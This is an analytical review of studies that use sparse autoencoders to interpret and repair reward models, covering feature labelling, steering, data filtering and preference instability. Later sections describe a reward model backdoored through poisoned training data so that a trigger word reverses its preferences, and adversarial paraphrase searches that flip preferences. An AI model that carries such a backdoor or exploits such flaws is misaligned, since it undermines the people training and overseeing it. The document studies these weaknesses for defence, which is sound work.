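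Researchers can't make this distinction by changing the labels, because that leaves the original reward model's features unchanged. They instead train a different model on the relabeled data, and nobody examined that model's features. The experiment therefore comes close to describing the preference data, which researchers can also do without a reward model.

The 2026 revision partly tests causation by steering one feature, number 3389. GPT-4o described this feature as responding to refusals to take part in harmful activities and to text that discourages violence, hate speech and misinformation. In a randomly selected safety pair, raising the feature's strength increased the chosen answer's score from 4.72 to 5.94 but did not change the rejected answer's. Outside safety contexts, the average change was 0.02.

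This is good evidence that the reward model uses at least one of the features the method found. It doesn't show how much, because it comes from a single pair and because raising a feature is different from removing it. The model might respond strongly when the feature is raised far above its usual strength, yet still prefer the same answer by nearly the same margin when the feature is removed. The effect outside safety contexts may be tiny because steering multiplies a feature's existing strength, which would do nothing where the feature is inactive. Shi and colleagues take the result to show that the feature stays nearly inactive there, which supports the description of when it fires. They call these interventions preliminary and leave a fuller study of steering to later work.

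Ablating all 32 features together would fill most of this gap and take little compute. Training the SAE and extracting its features took about 15 hours on a consumer graphics card, a tenth of the time spent training the method's reward models.

### Removing the lowest-scoring pairs

If a high safety score marks pairs that teach safety, a very low one might mark pairs with wrong labels. In one pair with a score of −2.28, the user asks how to use someone's personal information without getting caught. The annotators chose the answer that gives advice on avoiding detection and rejected the one that recommends against it. Removing such pairs should help, so Shi and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring 2% to 10% of the data and trained again.

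Removing 4% of the data gave the 1B model its best result, raising safety accuracy from 92.30 to 94.20. This is much weaker evidence than the drop of 20 points, partly because 4% was the best of five settings. The reported percentages fit a test set of 740 safety pairs, so the gain amounts to about 14 pairs. Removing the same amounts of data at random gave accuracies between 91.22 and 92.97, a range almost as wide as the gain. In the earlier experiment, swapping 0.5% of the labels at random gave 93.24. Wrong labels can't have made the model better at judging safety, so differences of about a point evidently arise by chance from one training run to the next.

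Using the features to choose which pairs to remove probably gives a real gain of one or two points over random removal. The consistent advantage across settings is stronger evidence for this than the best single score. All five feature-guided removals gave the 1B model scores between 93.06 and 94.20, above every random removal. The 3B model scored 95.41 to 96.46 with feature-guided removal and 94.05 to 94.73 with random removal. The five runs are not independent, because the lowest-scoring 2% of pairs are also part of the lowest 4%, but a consistent advantage in both models is unlikely to be chance. A few of the figures, such as 96.46, don't correspond to a whole number of pairs out of 740. They may be averages over several runs, which would make them less variable than the figures for random removal.

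It's less clear that the gain comes from removing wrong labels. Several of the low-scoring pairs printed in the paper look correctly labelled. In one, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story. The chosen answer explains how to create foreboding, the rejected one refuses to help with poisoning living beings, and the pair scores −1.39. In another, a user asks how to make an animated GIF from a copyrighted cartoon for personal use. The chosen answer helps and mentions that the law is unclear, the rejected one refuses, and the pair scores −3.94. Training on pairs like these discourages a reward model from favouring needless refusals. If the discarded data contained many of them, removing it would have made the new model penalise refusals less in general.

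RewardBench could help to check this, because its safety part includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, where the helpful answer should score higher than a refusal. The single safety figure combines these with truly dangerous requests. Separate figures would show whether the model got better at telling the two apart or just came to prefer refusals.

### Feature 1472: a topic or a stance?

Feature 1472 has the highest contrast score, +0.59, which means that it is on average at least 3.9 times as strong in chosen answers as in rejected ones. GPT-4o gave it the top rating for relevance to safety and described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Taken literally, this description implies that annotators of a safety dataset systematically chose the harmful answers.

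In the paper's illustration, a pair of answers about classism, Shi and colleagues attribute the reward model's preference for the chosen answer to the strong activation of feature 1472. If the feature's description were right, the model would have preferred that answer because it promotes prejudice against poor people, which is surely not what they mean. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues built a reward model that computes its score from features, and those labelled as harmful have negative weights, as one would expect if such labels are accurate.

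One possible explanation is that the feature responds to a topic, such as discrimination, whatever the answer's attitude towards it. GPT-4o would then have misread many passages about discrimination as promoting it. But the two answers in a pair share a prompt and usually a topic, so a feature that responds only to topic should have a contrast score near zero. It could reach 0.59 only if refusals name the problem much more often than harmful answers do. That may happen, because an answer that refuses to write a classist joke may explain that such jokes "reinforce harmful stereotypes", while the joke itself would contain the stereotype without naming it.

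The other explanation is that the feature responds to the stance of objecting to harmful material. This explains the contrast score directly and seems more likely. Testing the feature on new texts could show which explanation is right. A topic feature should fire on a classist joke, on an objection to the joke and on a neutral history of the class system. A feature for objecting should fire on the objection, and perhaps on a refusal to explain how to pick a lock, but not on the joke. If the feature fired only on the joke, GPT-4o's description would be right, and the contrast score would need another explanation.

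A similar mix-up seems to affect feature 11702, which the paper names "harmful or unsafe content" and lists among the features of unsafe behaviour. The paper's longer explanation of the feature describes activations that emphasise *avoiding* harmful content and promoting respect and consent. One example pair responds to a request for tips on performing a backstab in the video game *Dark Souls*. The chosen answer gives the tips, and the rejected answer is a refusal on the ground that backstabbing is not a safe or positive activity. A feature for excessive caution would fit both the explanation and the example, and it would make sense for such a feature to be stronger in rejected answers.

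Neither of the paper's main checks could have caught such mistakes. GPT-4o's rating measures relevance to safety, and a passage that condemns discrimination is as relevant as one that promotes it. The label swaps use the features' strengths, not their descriptions, so the results would have been the same if every description had been reversed. But a developer who read that feature 1472 promotes harmful content, and suppressed it to make the reward model safer, might well remove part of the model's preference for answers that object to harm.

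## Reward models that compute their score from features

Riggs and Brinkmann, like Shi and colleagues, attached an SAE to a reward model that already computed scores without it. Part of the score could therefore come from the SAE's reconstruction error, which no list of features would account for. In August 2025, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem with the sparse autoencoder-enhanced reward model (SARM), whose head receives only feature strengths. This makes it easy to split the score into contributions from each feature, but it is less clear what those contributions mean.

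### How SARM computes a score

The larger SARM starts from a Llama-3 model with eight billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues first trained a TopK SAE on activations from halfway up this model, using about a billion tokens of web text. They used only the activation at the last token of each sentence, usually a punctuation mark, as Shi and colleagues did in their second stage of training.

They then discarded every layer above the halfway point, along with the SAE's decoder, and attached a linear head to the encoder. To score an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the remaining layers read both and produce an activation at the final token. The encoder turns this activation into feature strengths $z_i$, and the head adds them up with one learned weight $w_i$ per feature:

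$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i \, w_i .$$

An activation in this model has 4,096 entries, and the dictionary is 16 times as large, so $M$ = 65,536. The SAE keeps 192 features active (3/64 of 4,096), or 0.3% of the dictionary, so each score is a sum of at most 192 terms. The difference between two answers' scores can involve up to 384 features if the answers share none.

Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss on a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs from Skywork, a developer of open reward models. It adjusts the head's weights and the language model's remaining layers, while the encoder stays frozen.

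In the earlier example with the apology feature, the reconstruction error changed both answers' scores. That can't happen in SARM, because information the encoder misses never reaches the head. Ablation is also trivial, because removing feature $i$ changes the score by exactly $-z_i w_i$ and there are no later layers for the change to affect.

### Comparing the labels with the texts

Zhang and colleagues labeled the features by running the trained SARM on RM-Bench, a preference dataset it had not been trained on, and giving GPT-4o the passages that activated each feature. These are four of their examples.

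| Feature | Label | Weight (× 10⁻⁴) | Passages that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58353 | Calculations and programming | +8.01 | The final answers to a chemistry problem and a maths problem; a sentence on the benefits of reusable code |
| 60427 | Ethical considerations | +7.06 | An offer to answer further questions; advice never to ask for sensitive information by email; a suggestion to discuss equality and respect instead |
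| 13950 | Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 | A bar joke about nationalities; advice to keep a low profile and use aliases; "And if you die, don't say I didn't warn you" |
| 17289 | Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 | A passage encouraging suicide; a description of services that steal credit card details; advice to delete evidence of hacking |

The signs are as one would hope, and the label of feature 17289 fits all three of its passages, but the other labels fit less well. The passages for feature 13950 include advice about aliases, which isn't derogatory and would fit better under feature 17289. In its longer explanation of feature 13950, GPT-4o gets around this by describing the passages as derogatory, offensive "or illegal", and then reports no significant deviations from the pattern. Adding categories in this way can make a label cover nearly any set of bad answers.

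The label "ethical considerations" is more doubtful. An offer to answer more questions has nothing to do with ethics, and the suggestion to discuss equality "instead" reads like the end of a refusal. A feature for courteous closing sentences would explain both. Zhang and colleagues list another positively weighted feature in the appendix to their preprint, "guidance and support", that fires on almost the same offer of further help. If the "ethical considerations" feature rewards friendly closings rather than ethical reasoning, a policy trained on the scores can earn that reward by adding a friendly last line to any response.

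Another problem is that the sentence about reusable code also appears among the passages for feature 5500, which GPT-4o labelled "general advice" and which has a weight of +7.63 × 10⁻⁴. A sentence can activate two features for different reasons, but all three passages for feature 58353 are conclusions, and so are those for feature 5500, one of which ends with "Happy reading!" SARM reads its features at the end of the answer, so some of them may respond to whether the answer ends properly. One could test whether feature 58353 responds to the mathematics or the ending by cutting off a good calculation just before its last sentence, or by adding a neat conclusion to a bad one.

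A label can also mislead by leaving out context. Feature 34669, labelled "risk-taking and consequences", has the most negative weight of the ten features with printed passages, −8.85 × 10⁻⁴. Its passages all come from advice to criminals, such as a reminder that a thief should be prepared for the consequences. A developer who read only the label might worry that SARM penalises warnings about risky medicines or investments. The passages don't show whether the feature would fire on a doctor's warning.

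GPT-4o also graded each feature from 1 to 5 for how consistently its passages fit a pattern. It produced the explanation and the grade together from the same passages, so the grade is not an independent check on the explanation.

The printed weights don't show how much a feature matters either, because its effect on the score also depends on its strength, and the paper gives no typical strengths. A feature with a weight of 8 × 10⁻⁴ needs a strength of 1,250 to add one point to the score by itself. If all 192 active features had positive weights of that size, an average strength of about 6.5 would be enough. Readers therefore can't tell whether a single feature could decide a comparison or whether the preference is spread thinly over the whole list.

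### Changing one weight

Zhang and colleagues tested whether they could adjust the model's preferences through a single feature. They ranked the features, much as Shi and colleagues had done, by how much their activation differed between chosen and rejected answers in RM-Bench's safety section. They then multiplied the top feature's weight by a constant and scored the answers in RewardBench 2, the successor to the benchmark Shi and colleagues used.

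The scores of chosen answers to safety prompts rose clearly, but all other scores, including those of rejected answers to the same prompts, barely moved. The published test is better than the preprint's, where the researchers picked the feature using RewardBench 2's own safety section and compared safety data only with unrelated data. A feature that responded to dangerous topics would have passed the preprint's test, because it would have raised the scores of safe and unsafe answers alike.

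The newer comparison could still hide some of this because it pools the rejected safety answers with all the answers to non-safety prompts. A moderate shift among the rejected safety answers might be hard to see in the combined distribution. Separate plots for the chosen and rejected safety answers would show whether there was such a shift, and so would the change in accuracy on safety pairs, which the paper doesn't report.

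Zhang and colleagues conclude that the features are "causally controllable". In SARM this follows from the formula. Multiplying $w_i$ by a constant $c$ changes the score by $(c-1)\,z_i w_i$, so no experiment was needed to show that the feature affects the score. The experiment did usefully show that this feature is active on safe answers to safety prompts and rarely elsewhere. But this is a finding about one feature out of 65,536, chosen because it had already shown this pattern on similar data. The paper also doesn't give the feature's label, so the test is not evidence for any of the descriptions.

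### Accuracy, and what it owes to the features

In the paper's comparison on RewardBench 2, SARM scored 73.6, GPT-4.1 scored 72.3, and Skywork's own eight-billion-parameter reward model scored 71.8. Zhang and colleagues describe SARM's result as the best of all the models and keep this claim in their March 2026 version, but it only holds for the models in their table. According to the model card, *SARM*, the model ranked 18th on the benchmark's public leaderboard on 11 December 2025 with a score of 73.79, and GPT-4.1 ranked 22nd.

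SARM was a good reward model for its size, about four billion parameters, but not the best. The overall score is the average of six categories, and about two thirds of SARM's lead over the Skywork model comes from one of them, "ties", where questions have several equally correct answers. SARM did worse on safety, scoring 91.3 against the Skywork model's 94.2.

Two variants show what the SAE contributed:

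- With an SAE trained on every token instead of the last token of each sentence, the score fell to 71.5.
- With a randomly initialised layer of the same size in place of the SAE's encoder, it fell to 68.4.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop of 5.2 points to the loss of interpretable features. The drop looks too large to be chance, since the score only varied between 62.5 and 63.9 when they changed the dictionary size in a smaller SARM. But a pretrained encoder could help simply because it preserves more of the activation's information, whether or not a person can interpret its features.

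The 68.4 is more informative than the drop. The model that achieved it had no pretrained features, yet it outscored four of the twelve outside models in the table, including GPT-4o at 64.9. A reward model with this structure can evidently reach respectable accuracy without starting from meaningful features, so SARM's accuracy is not evidence that its labels are right. Zhang and colleagues also did not test an ordinary scalar head on the same half of the same language model, which would have shown what is gained or lost by computing the score from features.

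Reducing the smaller model's active features from 144 to 48 lowered its score only from 62.5 to 62.0. If this also holds for the larger model, SARM could score each answer with far fewer than 192 terms, which would make its explanations shorter.

### An exact sum of what?

SARM and ordinary reward models both compute the score as an exact weighted sum. An ordinary model sums over the 4,096 or so entries of its final activation, which have no clear meaning, so the exact sum doesn't make the model transparent. SARM replaces these entries with features that are supposed to have clear meanings, so its claim to transparency depends entirely on the feature labels.

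One reason for doubt is that the layers below the encoder keep changing after the SAE is trained. The encoder was trained on activations from the original Llama model, but during reward training the Bradley-Terry loss changes those activations in whatever way raises the scores of chosen answers. Suppose a feature originally responded to polite closing sentences and has a positive weight. If annotators also tend to choose answers with working code, the lower layers can raise the scores of those answers by changing their activations to trigger the politeness feature. The loss has no term that keeps the feature's meaning fixed or measures how well the SAE reconstructs the new activations.

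The encoder may be mismatched to its input even before this happens. In the paper's diagram of SARM, the example passages end with the marker that closes a chat turn, which doesn't occur in ordinary web text. If SARM reads its features at that marker, the encoder is processing a kind of activation that wasn't in its training data.

GPT-4o labelled the features after reward training, so its labels describe the features as they were after the drift. Researchers expect each SAE feature to respond mostly to one concept because of how the SAE was trained, but that argument no longer applies once the activations have drifted. Drift may be one reason some features fire on both aliases and bar jokes, though SAE features often mix unrelated concepts without it.

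The features may not have changed much, because reward training took only about 470 steps (three passes through the data in batches of 512 pairs) at a low learning rate. An easy check would be to run the same texts through the original and retrained layers and correlate each feature's strengths between the two. A feature with a correlation near 1 has kept its meaning. Freezing the lower layers as well would remove the problem but would probably reduce accuracy.

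Zhang and colleagues could describe only part of the dictionary, because many features never fire on the texts used for labelling. They write that any reward SARM assigns comes down to a small set of features that people can interpret, but this holds only if the features active on the answer being scored have good labels. They also acknowledge that SAE training "offers no guarantees" that features will match human concepts.

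SARM makes it possible to measure precisely how much of the score gap in a preference pair comes from well-understood features. The gap is a sum of known terms, so a researcher can add up the terms whose labels have passed some test and divide by the total. Suppose the gap is 2 points and ten well-understood features contribute 0.6. The remaining 1.4 points come from features whose meanings are unknown. Riggs and Brinkmann needed a new ablation run for each estimate. With SARM, an estimate takes one addition per feature and could cover a whole benchmark, but Zhang and colleagues don't report it.

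Even perfect labels would explain only the last step, where the features are summed into a score. The 16 layers of the language model before the encoder have already computed, by the final token, whether the code works or the advice is dangerous. If SARM gives a faulty proof a high score, the sum may show that the "calculations and programming" feature added half a point, but not why the lower layers represented the proof as sound.

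### SparseRM: directions from an unchanged model

A reward model can also use an SAE without retraining the language model. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses chat models with two to nine billion parameters and SAEs that others had published for them, and trains only a small network on top, with about 1,000 preference pairs for each task.

They first looked for features that distinguish chosen from rejected answers. For each feature $j$, they computed the share of chosen answers on which it was active at the last token, $\mu_c^j$, and the same share for rejected answers, $\mu_r^j$. They kept the 128 features with the largest values of $\mu_c^j - \mu_r^j$ and the 128 with the most negative values. This method counts only whether a feature is active, so it would miss a feature that is always active but much stronger in chosen answers.

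SparseRM doesn't use the strengths of these 256 features. It takes the direction $d_j$ of each one from the SAE's decoder and measures how far the activation $x$ extends along it:

$$p_j = x \cdot d_j .$$

A network with one hidden layer of 512 units turns the 256 numbers into a score $s$. Its loss is $\max(0,\ \gamma - (s_c - s_r))$, which is zero when the chosen answer's score $s_c$ exceeds the rejected answer's score $s_r$ by at least $\gamma$.

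Liu and colleagues tested SparseRM on safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, on pairs from red-teaming (attempts to provoke harmful answers), and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the nine-billion-parameter version preferred the right answer, for each type of input to its small network.

| Input | SafeRLHF | Red-teaming | TruthfulQA |
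|---|---|---|---|
| Selected directions (SparseRM) | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Strengths of SAE features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| The whole activation | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Random directions did nearly as well as the selected ones. On SafeRLHF, the selected directions classified only 14 more of the 1,000 test pairs correctly. This is unsurprising, because a few hundred random measurements of an activation preserve much of its information, and a network can be trained to predict the preference from them. The chat model already represents which answer is safer or truer, and SparseRM mostly extracts that information. Using SAE directions was no more accurate than using the whole activation.

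Liu and colleagues had a policy write a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, used the reward model to discard pairs in which the supposedly incorrect answer scored higher, and trained the policy on the rest. Filtering with SparseRM produced better policies than filtering with the whole-activation version on all three tasks, by 0.3 to 1.2 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that SparseRM's selected directions generalize better to text that differs from the training data.

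That may be right, but the margins are small, and each figure is the best of five rounds of training. The most important comparison, with random directions, is also missing here. If 256 random directions gave the same benefit, the advantage would come from having fewer inputs to overfit, not from the SAE.

### Four labels out of 256

To interpret SparseRM, Liu and colleagues looked up the ten most prominent features for TruthfulQA on Neuronpedia, a public site that collects feature labels. They found that four had to do with judging whether a statement is correct:

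- "Concluding or summarizing statements"
- "Negation or disagreement"
- "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling"
- "WRONG, untrue remarks"

From this they infer that the model has internal mechanisms for judging answers, which the SAE decodes. The label "WRONG, untrue remarks" does suggest such a mechanism, but the other three labels support the inference only weakly, and six of the top ten didn't fit at all. The label "negation or disagreement" also has a simpler explanation. TruthfulQA's questions are built around misconceptions, so a true answer often has to deny something. A feature that responds to the word "not" would therefore separate true answers from false ones on this dataset without any judgment of truth. Testing pairs in which the false answer contains the denial would distinguish between the two explanations.

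Neuronpedia's labels don't fully match the numbers SparseRM uses, because they describe texts on which a feature is active, whereas $p_j$ can be large when the feature is inactive. Suppose an activation consists only of feature 1 at strength 3, and the directions of features 1 and 2 (both of length one) have a cosine similarity of 0.3. Feature 2 has strength zero, but the activation still measures $3 \times 0.3 = 0.9$ along its direction. If feature 1 is labelled "joking" and feature 2 "untrue remarks", the 0.9 that SparseRM's network receives for "untrue remarks" comes entirely from "joking". The network then combines all 256 numbers in a non-linear way, so no fixed weight determines whether a direction raises or lowers the score. Liu and colleagues didn't remove or alter any of the labelled directions to see how the score changed.

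SparseRM has the stability that SARM lacks, because its language model never changes and the SAE's features keep their meaning, but its score is not an exact sum like SARM's. A frozen language model with a linear head on the feature strengths would have both properties. The feature-strengths row in the table is close to this design, except that it uses a non-linear network, and it was only about two points less accurate than SparseRM on each task. The three tasks are narrow, and a frozen model might lose much more on a broad benchmark such as RewardBench 2, where SARM could adapt its lower layers. Still, two points would be a small loss in accuracy for a reward model whose scores are exact sums of features that training hasn't altered.

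## Features that flip a reward model's preference when the wording changes

A reward model can prefer the right answer and then switch to the wrong one when someone rewords both. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (May 2026), Shunchang Liu, Xin Chen, Belen Martin Urcelay and Francesco Croce used SAE features to detect such switches and tried to undo them by suppressing some of the features. Detection worked very well, but suppression reliably undid only one of the three kinds of switch they studied. For paraphrases, a control experiment in their appendix suggests that the suppressed features had little to do with the switches.

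### What counts as unstable

Take a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, and let a tilde mark the same texts after a change of wording. People prefer the chosen answer both before and after the change. The reward model shows preference instability on this pair if

$$r(x,y_c) > r(x,y_r) \quad \text{but} \quad r(\tilde{x},\tilde{y}_c) < r(\tilde{x},\tilde{y}_r).$$

Ordinary rewording can flip a reward model's preference. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) had a language model paraphrase the prompts and answers in RewardBench, and a standard reward model's accuracy fell by 5.0 points on chat and 11.8 on safety. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models that judge behaviour from images. Under one kind of rewording, some general-purpose models switched their verdicts between success and failure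 in more than half of the cases.

To define an unstable feature, the researchers average each feature's strength $z_j$ over the tokens of an answer and take the difference between the two answers, ignoring its sign:

$$d_j = |z_j(x,y_c) - z_j(x,y_r)|.$$

Feature $j$ is unstable if this difference changes a lot, on average, when the wording changes:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,d_j - \tilde{d}_j\,]\,\big| > \tau,$$

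where $\tau$ is a chosen threshold and the average runs over preference pairs.

The reward doesn't appear in this definition, so a feature can be unstable without affecting any score. The definition can also miss a feature that matters. Suppose a feature adds half a point per unit of strength and has strength 3 in the chosen answer and 1 in the rejected one. If rewording swaps these strengths, the feature goes from favouring the chosen answer by one point to favouring the rejected one by the same amount. But $d_j$ is 2 both times, so the feature counts as stable. The researchers mention this sign problem and use a different rule to pick features for repair.

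### Three kinds of change, four reward models

The test cases come from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's preference data and from TruthfulQA. The researchers kept only pairs that the reward model judged correctly at first, then changed them in three ways.

- **Paraphrase.** The slope of the reward gap shows which words in each answer the gap is most sensitive to. GPT-4o rewrites those words while trying to keep the meaning, and the process repeats for up to 15 rounds, stopping as soon as the preference flips.
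- **Stock phrases.** The chosen answer gets a closing sentence that warns about its quality or safety, and the rejected answer gets one that praises it.
- **Trigger.** One of the reward models has learned from poisoned training data to reverse its preferences when a certain word appears in the prompt. The researchers add the word and leave both answers alone.

Two of the four reward models are recent Skywork models, built on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, which score 87.0 and 83.0 on RewardBench 2. The third, Beaver-7B, had special safety training but scores only 27.8, close to the 25 expected from guessing on most of the questions. The fourth is the poisoned model, which also has seven billion parameters and scores 41.8. A tenth of its training examples were poisoned.

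On the Anthropic data, the Llama-based Skywork model agreed with the annotators on 61.9% of pairs. Paraphrasing flipped 41.0% of those, giving 586 test cases, and stock phrases flipped 36.0%. The trigger flipped 92.5% of the poisoned model's correct preferences. The 41.0% comes from searching for wording that fools this particular model, so ordinary rewording should flip a much smaller share. The losses Wu and colleagues measured are a better guide to the effect of such rewording.

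The definition requires that people still prefer the same answer after each change, but this isn't certain because the researchers report no human judgments of the changed pairs. In one example, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better, and the chosen answer suggests breathing exercises instead. GPT-4o's rewrite keeps the advice but opens with "Wow" and calls alcohol the user's "go-to", which some readers might find too chummy for the subject. Stock phrases raise more doubt, since a reader could reasonably trust an answer less if it ends by warning that it may be misleading. The trigger doesn't have this problem, because it leaves the answers unchanged.

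The TruthfulQA results are less reliable than the Anthropic results because the TruthfulQA labels come from an automatic measure of similarity to reference answers. Some model-written answers labeled wrong may be right but worded differently. Both Skywork models matched these labels only 28.4% of the time, far less than chance.

### What the detector detects

For each reward model, the researchers trained a gated SAE with 16,384 features on activations from layer 12. A small neural network then used the differences $d_j$ for a pair to classify it as either an original or a changed version that had flipped the preference. On paraphrases for the Llama-based Skywork model, it was right 94.6% of the time. The same kind of network was right 50.9% of the time, about chance, when it used differences between raw activations instead. Results were similar for the other three models, with accuracies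 of 92.1% to 94.9% using SAE features and 51.4% to 56.1% using raw activations.

However, the classifier only had to tell flipped paraphrases from original answers, so it may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's editing rather than the flip. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) warns of this kind of mistake, where features separate two classes sharply but respond only to a shallow cue. The rewritten answers from the 59% of pairs where the search failed to flip the preference would have been a good control. If the classifier flagged those too, it would be detecting rewriting rather than flips.

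An appendix test suggests that the classifier relies partly on the style of the paraphrases. When Claude wrote them instead of GPT-4o, the same classifier's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5%. With stock phrases in a new style, it fell from 93.9% to 83.1%. Raw activations still did worse, at 53.5% and 54.9%. Some of the drop comes from the classifier's decision threshold, since it still scored one of Claude's flipped paraphrases as more suspicious than an original pair about 90% of the time. The features therefore respond to something the two rewriters have in common, but that could still be a general mark of rewriting. Detection also worked slightly better in earlier layers, as one would expect if the classifier relies on wording.

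The poor result for raw activations is also odd, because Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained classifiers on 113 datasets and found that SAE features gave no consistent advantage over raw activations, even with scarce or noisy data. SAEs looked promising for information spread over several tokens, but simple baselines without SAEs matched them once the researchers improved those baselines.

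Averaging over tokens may explain much of the difference. Suppose a rewrite changes one entry of the activation by +1 at one token and by −1 at another. The average doesn't change, so a classifier that receives averaged activations can't detect the rewrite. An SAE sets negative values to zero before the averaging, so one feature can record the +1 and another the −1, and both remain in the average. A layer with random weights could preserve this information in the same way. Zhang and colleagues used a random layer as a control for SARM, and the same control would have been useful here.

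The appendix adds two other baselines for the poisoned model, a linear classifier and one that first compresses the raw activations. Both were at chance on paraphrases, with accuracies of 49.2% and 48.6%. On triggers, the second rated the changed pair as more suspicious than the original only 32.7% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. A classifier can do this badly if the original version of a pair is in its training data and the changed version is in the test data. The two versions have almost the same raw activations, so a classifier that has memorised the original as "unchanged" gives the wrong answer for the changed version. If the data were split this way, the test was unfairly hard for raw activations, and the 50.9% understates what they contain.

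### From detection to repair

Neither the contrast scores that Shi and colleagues used nor even a perfect detector can show which features affect the reward. Features that respond to wording without affecting the score are probably common. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that features closely tied to the input rarely have a clear effect on the output. In the first half of the network, features mostly detected patterns in the input and had almost no direct effect on the next word. The study used Gemma models that generate text, so its findings may not fully apply to reward models, but layer 12 of the 32-layer Llama model is also in the first half. Even when a feature affects the output, its effect can be hard to guess from its label. For example, one feature in *From Input to Output* (2026) fires on currency terms and makes words such as "Somalia"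 and "Mexican" more likely.

Repair is a better test of causation because it changes what the reward model computes. The test set includes only pairs that the model gets right before the wording changes and wrong afterward, so any accuracy above zero on the changed pairs counts as repair.

In the first method, suppression, the researchers picked the 200 features whose average strength rose most when the wording changed and set them almost exactly to zero. On the Llama-based Skywork model, this restored the right preference in 29.5% of paraphrase cases, but it also made the model wrong on 14.2% of the original pairs, which it had previously judged correctly. At these rates, suppressing the features for every pair would correct more preferences than it spoiled only if more than about a third of the pairs had flipped.

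The second method adds a learned correction to the reward model's score without changing the model. The correction is a weighted sum of the normalised feature strengths. It is trained to put changed pairs back in the right order, with a penalty for altering the scores of original answers. It restored the right order in 20.5% of paraphrase cases and broke it in 6.2% of the original pairs.

Suppressing the flagged features leaves about 70% of the paraphrase flips in place. The simplest explanation is that these features are only part of the cause. One reason may be that the selection rule picks only features that become stronger when the text is paraphrased. A paraphrase also removes words, and suppressing other features can't restore the ones those words activated.

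### Random features repair paraphrases just as well

The appendix includes a control that the other studies of reward models lack. The researchers suppressed 200 randomly chosen features in the poisoned model. They also trained the correction on raw activations. The table gives the percentage of flipped pairs that each method restored on the Anthropic data.

| Method | Paraphrase | Stock phrases | Trigger |
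|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress 200 random features | 34.8 | 27.0 | 14.1 |
| Suppress the 200 flagged features | 35.4 | 50.4 | 95.1 |
| Correction from raw activations | 18.6 | 74.9 | 14.0 |
| Correction from SAE features | 26.6 | 92.0 | 21.3 |

For paraphrases, the flagged features did no better than random ones. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 158 pairs, so the difference between 34.8% and 35.4% is a single pair.

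Removing random features restores some preferences because the method first replaces the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which also removes the reconstruction error. The 200 random features are only 1.2% of the dictionary, and most of them will be inactive on a given answer. The paraphrase search stops as soon as the preference flips, which leaves many pairs almost tied, so any disturbance will flip some of them back, whether or not it is related to the cause of the flip. It will also break some original pairs. Removing the random features broke 13.3% of them, compared with 15.2% for the flagged ones.

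Running the reward model on the reconstruction without suppressing any features would measure this disturbance directly. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) uses this baseline when it measures the effects of ablation. Without this baseline, and without a random control for the Skywork models, it's unclear how much of the 29.5% on the Llama-based model is due to the flagged features, and it could be very little.

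The trigger results are much stronger. Suppressing the flagged features restored 95.1% of the preferences, compared with 14.1% for random features. It broke only 4.4% of the original pairs. This is good evidence that the flagged features carry the trigger's signal to later layers, which then reverse the preference.

The correction probably did badly on triggers because the trigger is in the prompt, so it affects the features of both answers in much the same way. The corrections to their scores therefore largely cancel out. To undo the flip, the correction would have to depend on which answer is better. It did restore 91.5% of trigger cases on TruthfulQA, but there the right answers came from the dataset and the wrong ones from language models, which may make them easy to tell apart by style.

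Stock phrases were easier to correct for, because the correction could learn to add points for a closing warning and subtract them for closing praise. That would restore nearly every test case, but it would also add points to a dangerous answer that ends with a deserved warning. The researchers didn't test phrases with the praise on the better answer. Most of the success also didn't require the SAE, since a correction from raw activations restored 74.9%. With new stock phrases, the correction on the Llama-based Skywork model restored 68.7%, down from 81.3% with the familiar ones. For Claude's paraphrases, both methods restored only 17.8%.

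In its ICML abstract, *Preference Instability in Reward Models* presents as a hypothesis the claim that brittle features cause the instability, but its conclusion treats the claim as established. The evidence supports the stronger version for the trigger, but the claim is still a hypothesis for paraphrases.

Retraining can also make a reward model less sensitive to paraphrases. Wu and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss whenever an answer and its paraphrase received different scores. The drop in accuracy under paraphrasing shrank from 11.8 to 3.9 percentage points on safety and from 5.0 to 1.4 on chat, but it hardly changed on harder chat questions and grew slightly on reasoning. The retrained model was also less accurate on the original safety questions (78.9% compared with 84.6%). This method doesn't need an SAE, but it doesn't identify what made the model unstable.

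### Why suppression damaged other judgments

Suppressing the paraphrase features lowered the Qwen-based model's score on RewardBench 2 from 83.0 to 59.6. Accuracy fell from 73.2% to 37.2% on mathematics and from 84.3% to 30.4% on questions with several equally correct answers. The safety score rose slightly, from 92.0% to 93.1%.

The SAE's training data may explain why suppressing the unstable features hurts judgments of mathematics. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) released the SAEs on the page *SAE Checkpoints for Preference Instability Detection and Mitigation*, which gives the training set as about 16 million tokens from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data. An SAE trained on so little besides conversations about safety will probably reconstruct activations for mathematics badly, and suppression passes those reconstructions on to the rest of the network. This explanation is simpler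 than supposing that the unstable features are also essential for judging mathematics.

Two other results fit this explanation. The researchers chose which features to suppress separately for paraphrases and stock phrases on each dataset, yet the Qwen-based model's score fell to between 57.9 and 59.8 in all four cases. If the loss of those features caused the drop, the scores should vary more, unless the four sets of features were nearly the same. The learned correction, which uses the SAE's features but leaves the original activations in place, kept the score at 83.0 for paraphrases. Adding the reconstruction error back after suppressing the features might avoid most of the damage and would more cleanly test what the features do.

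### Features without labels

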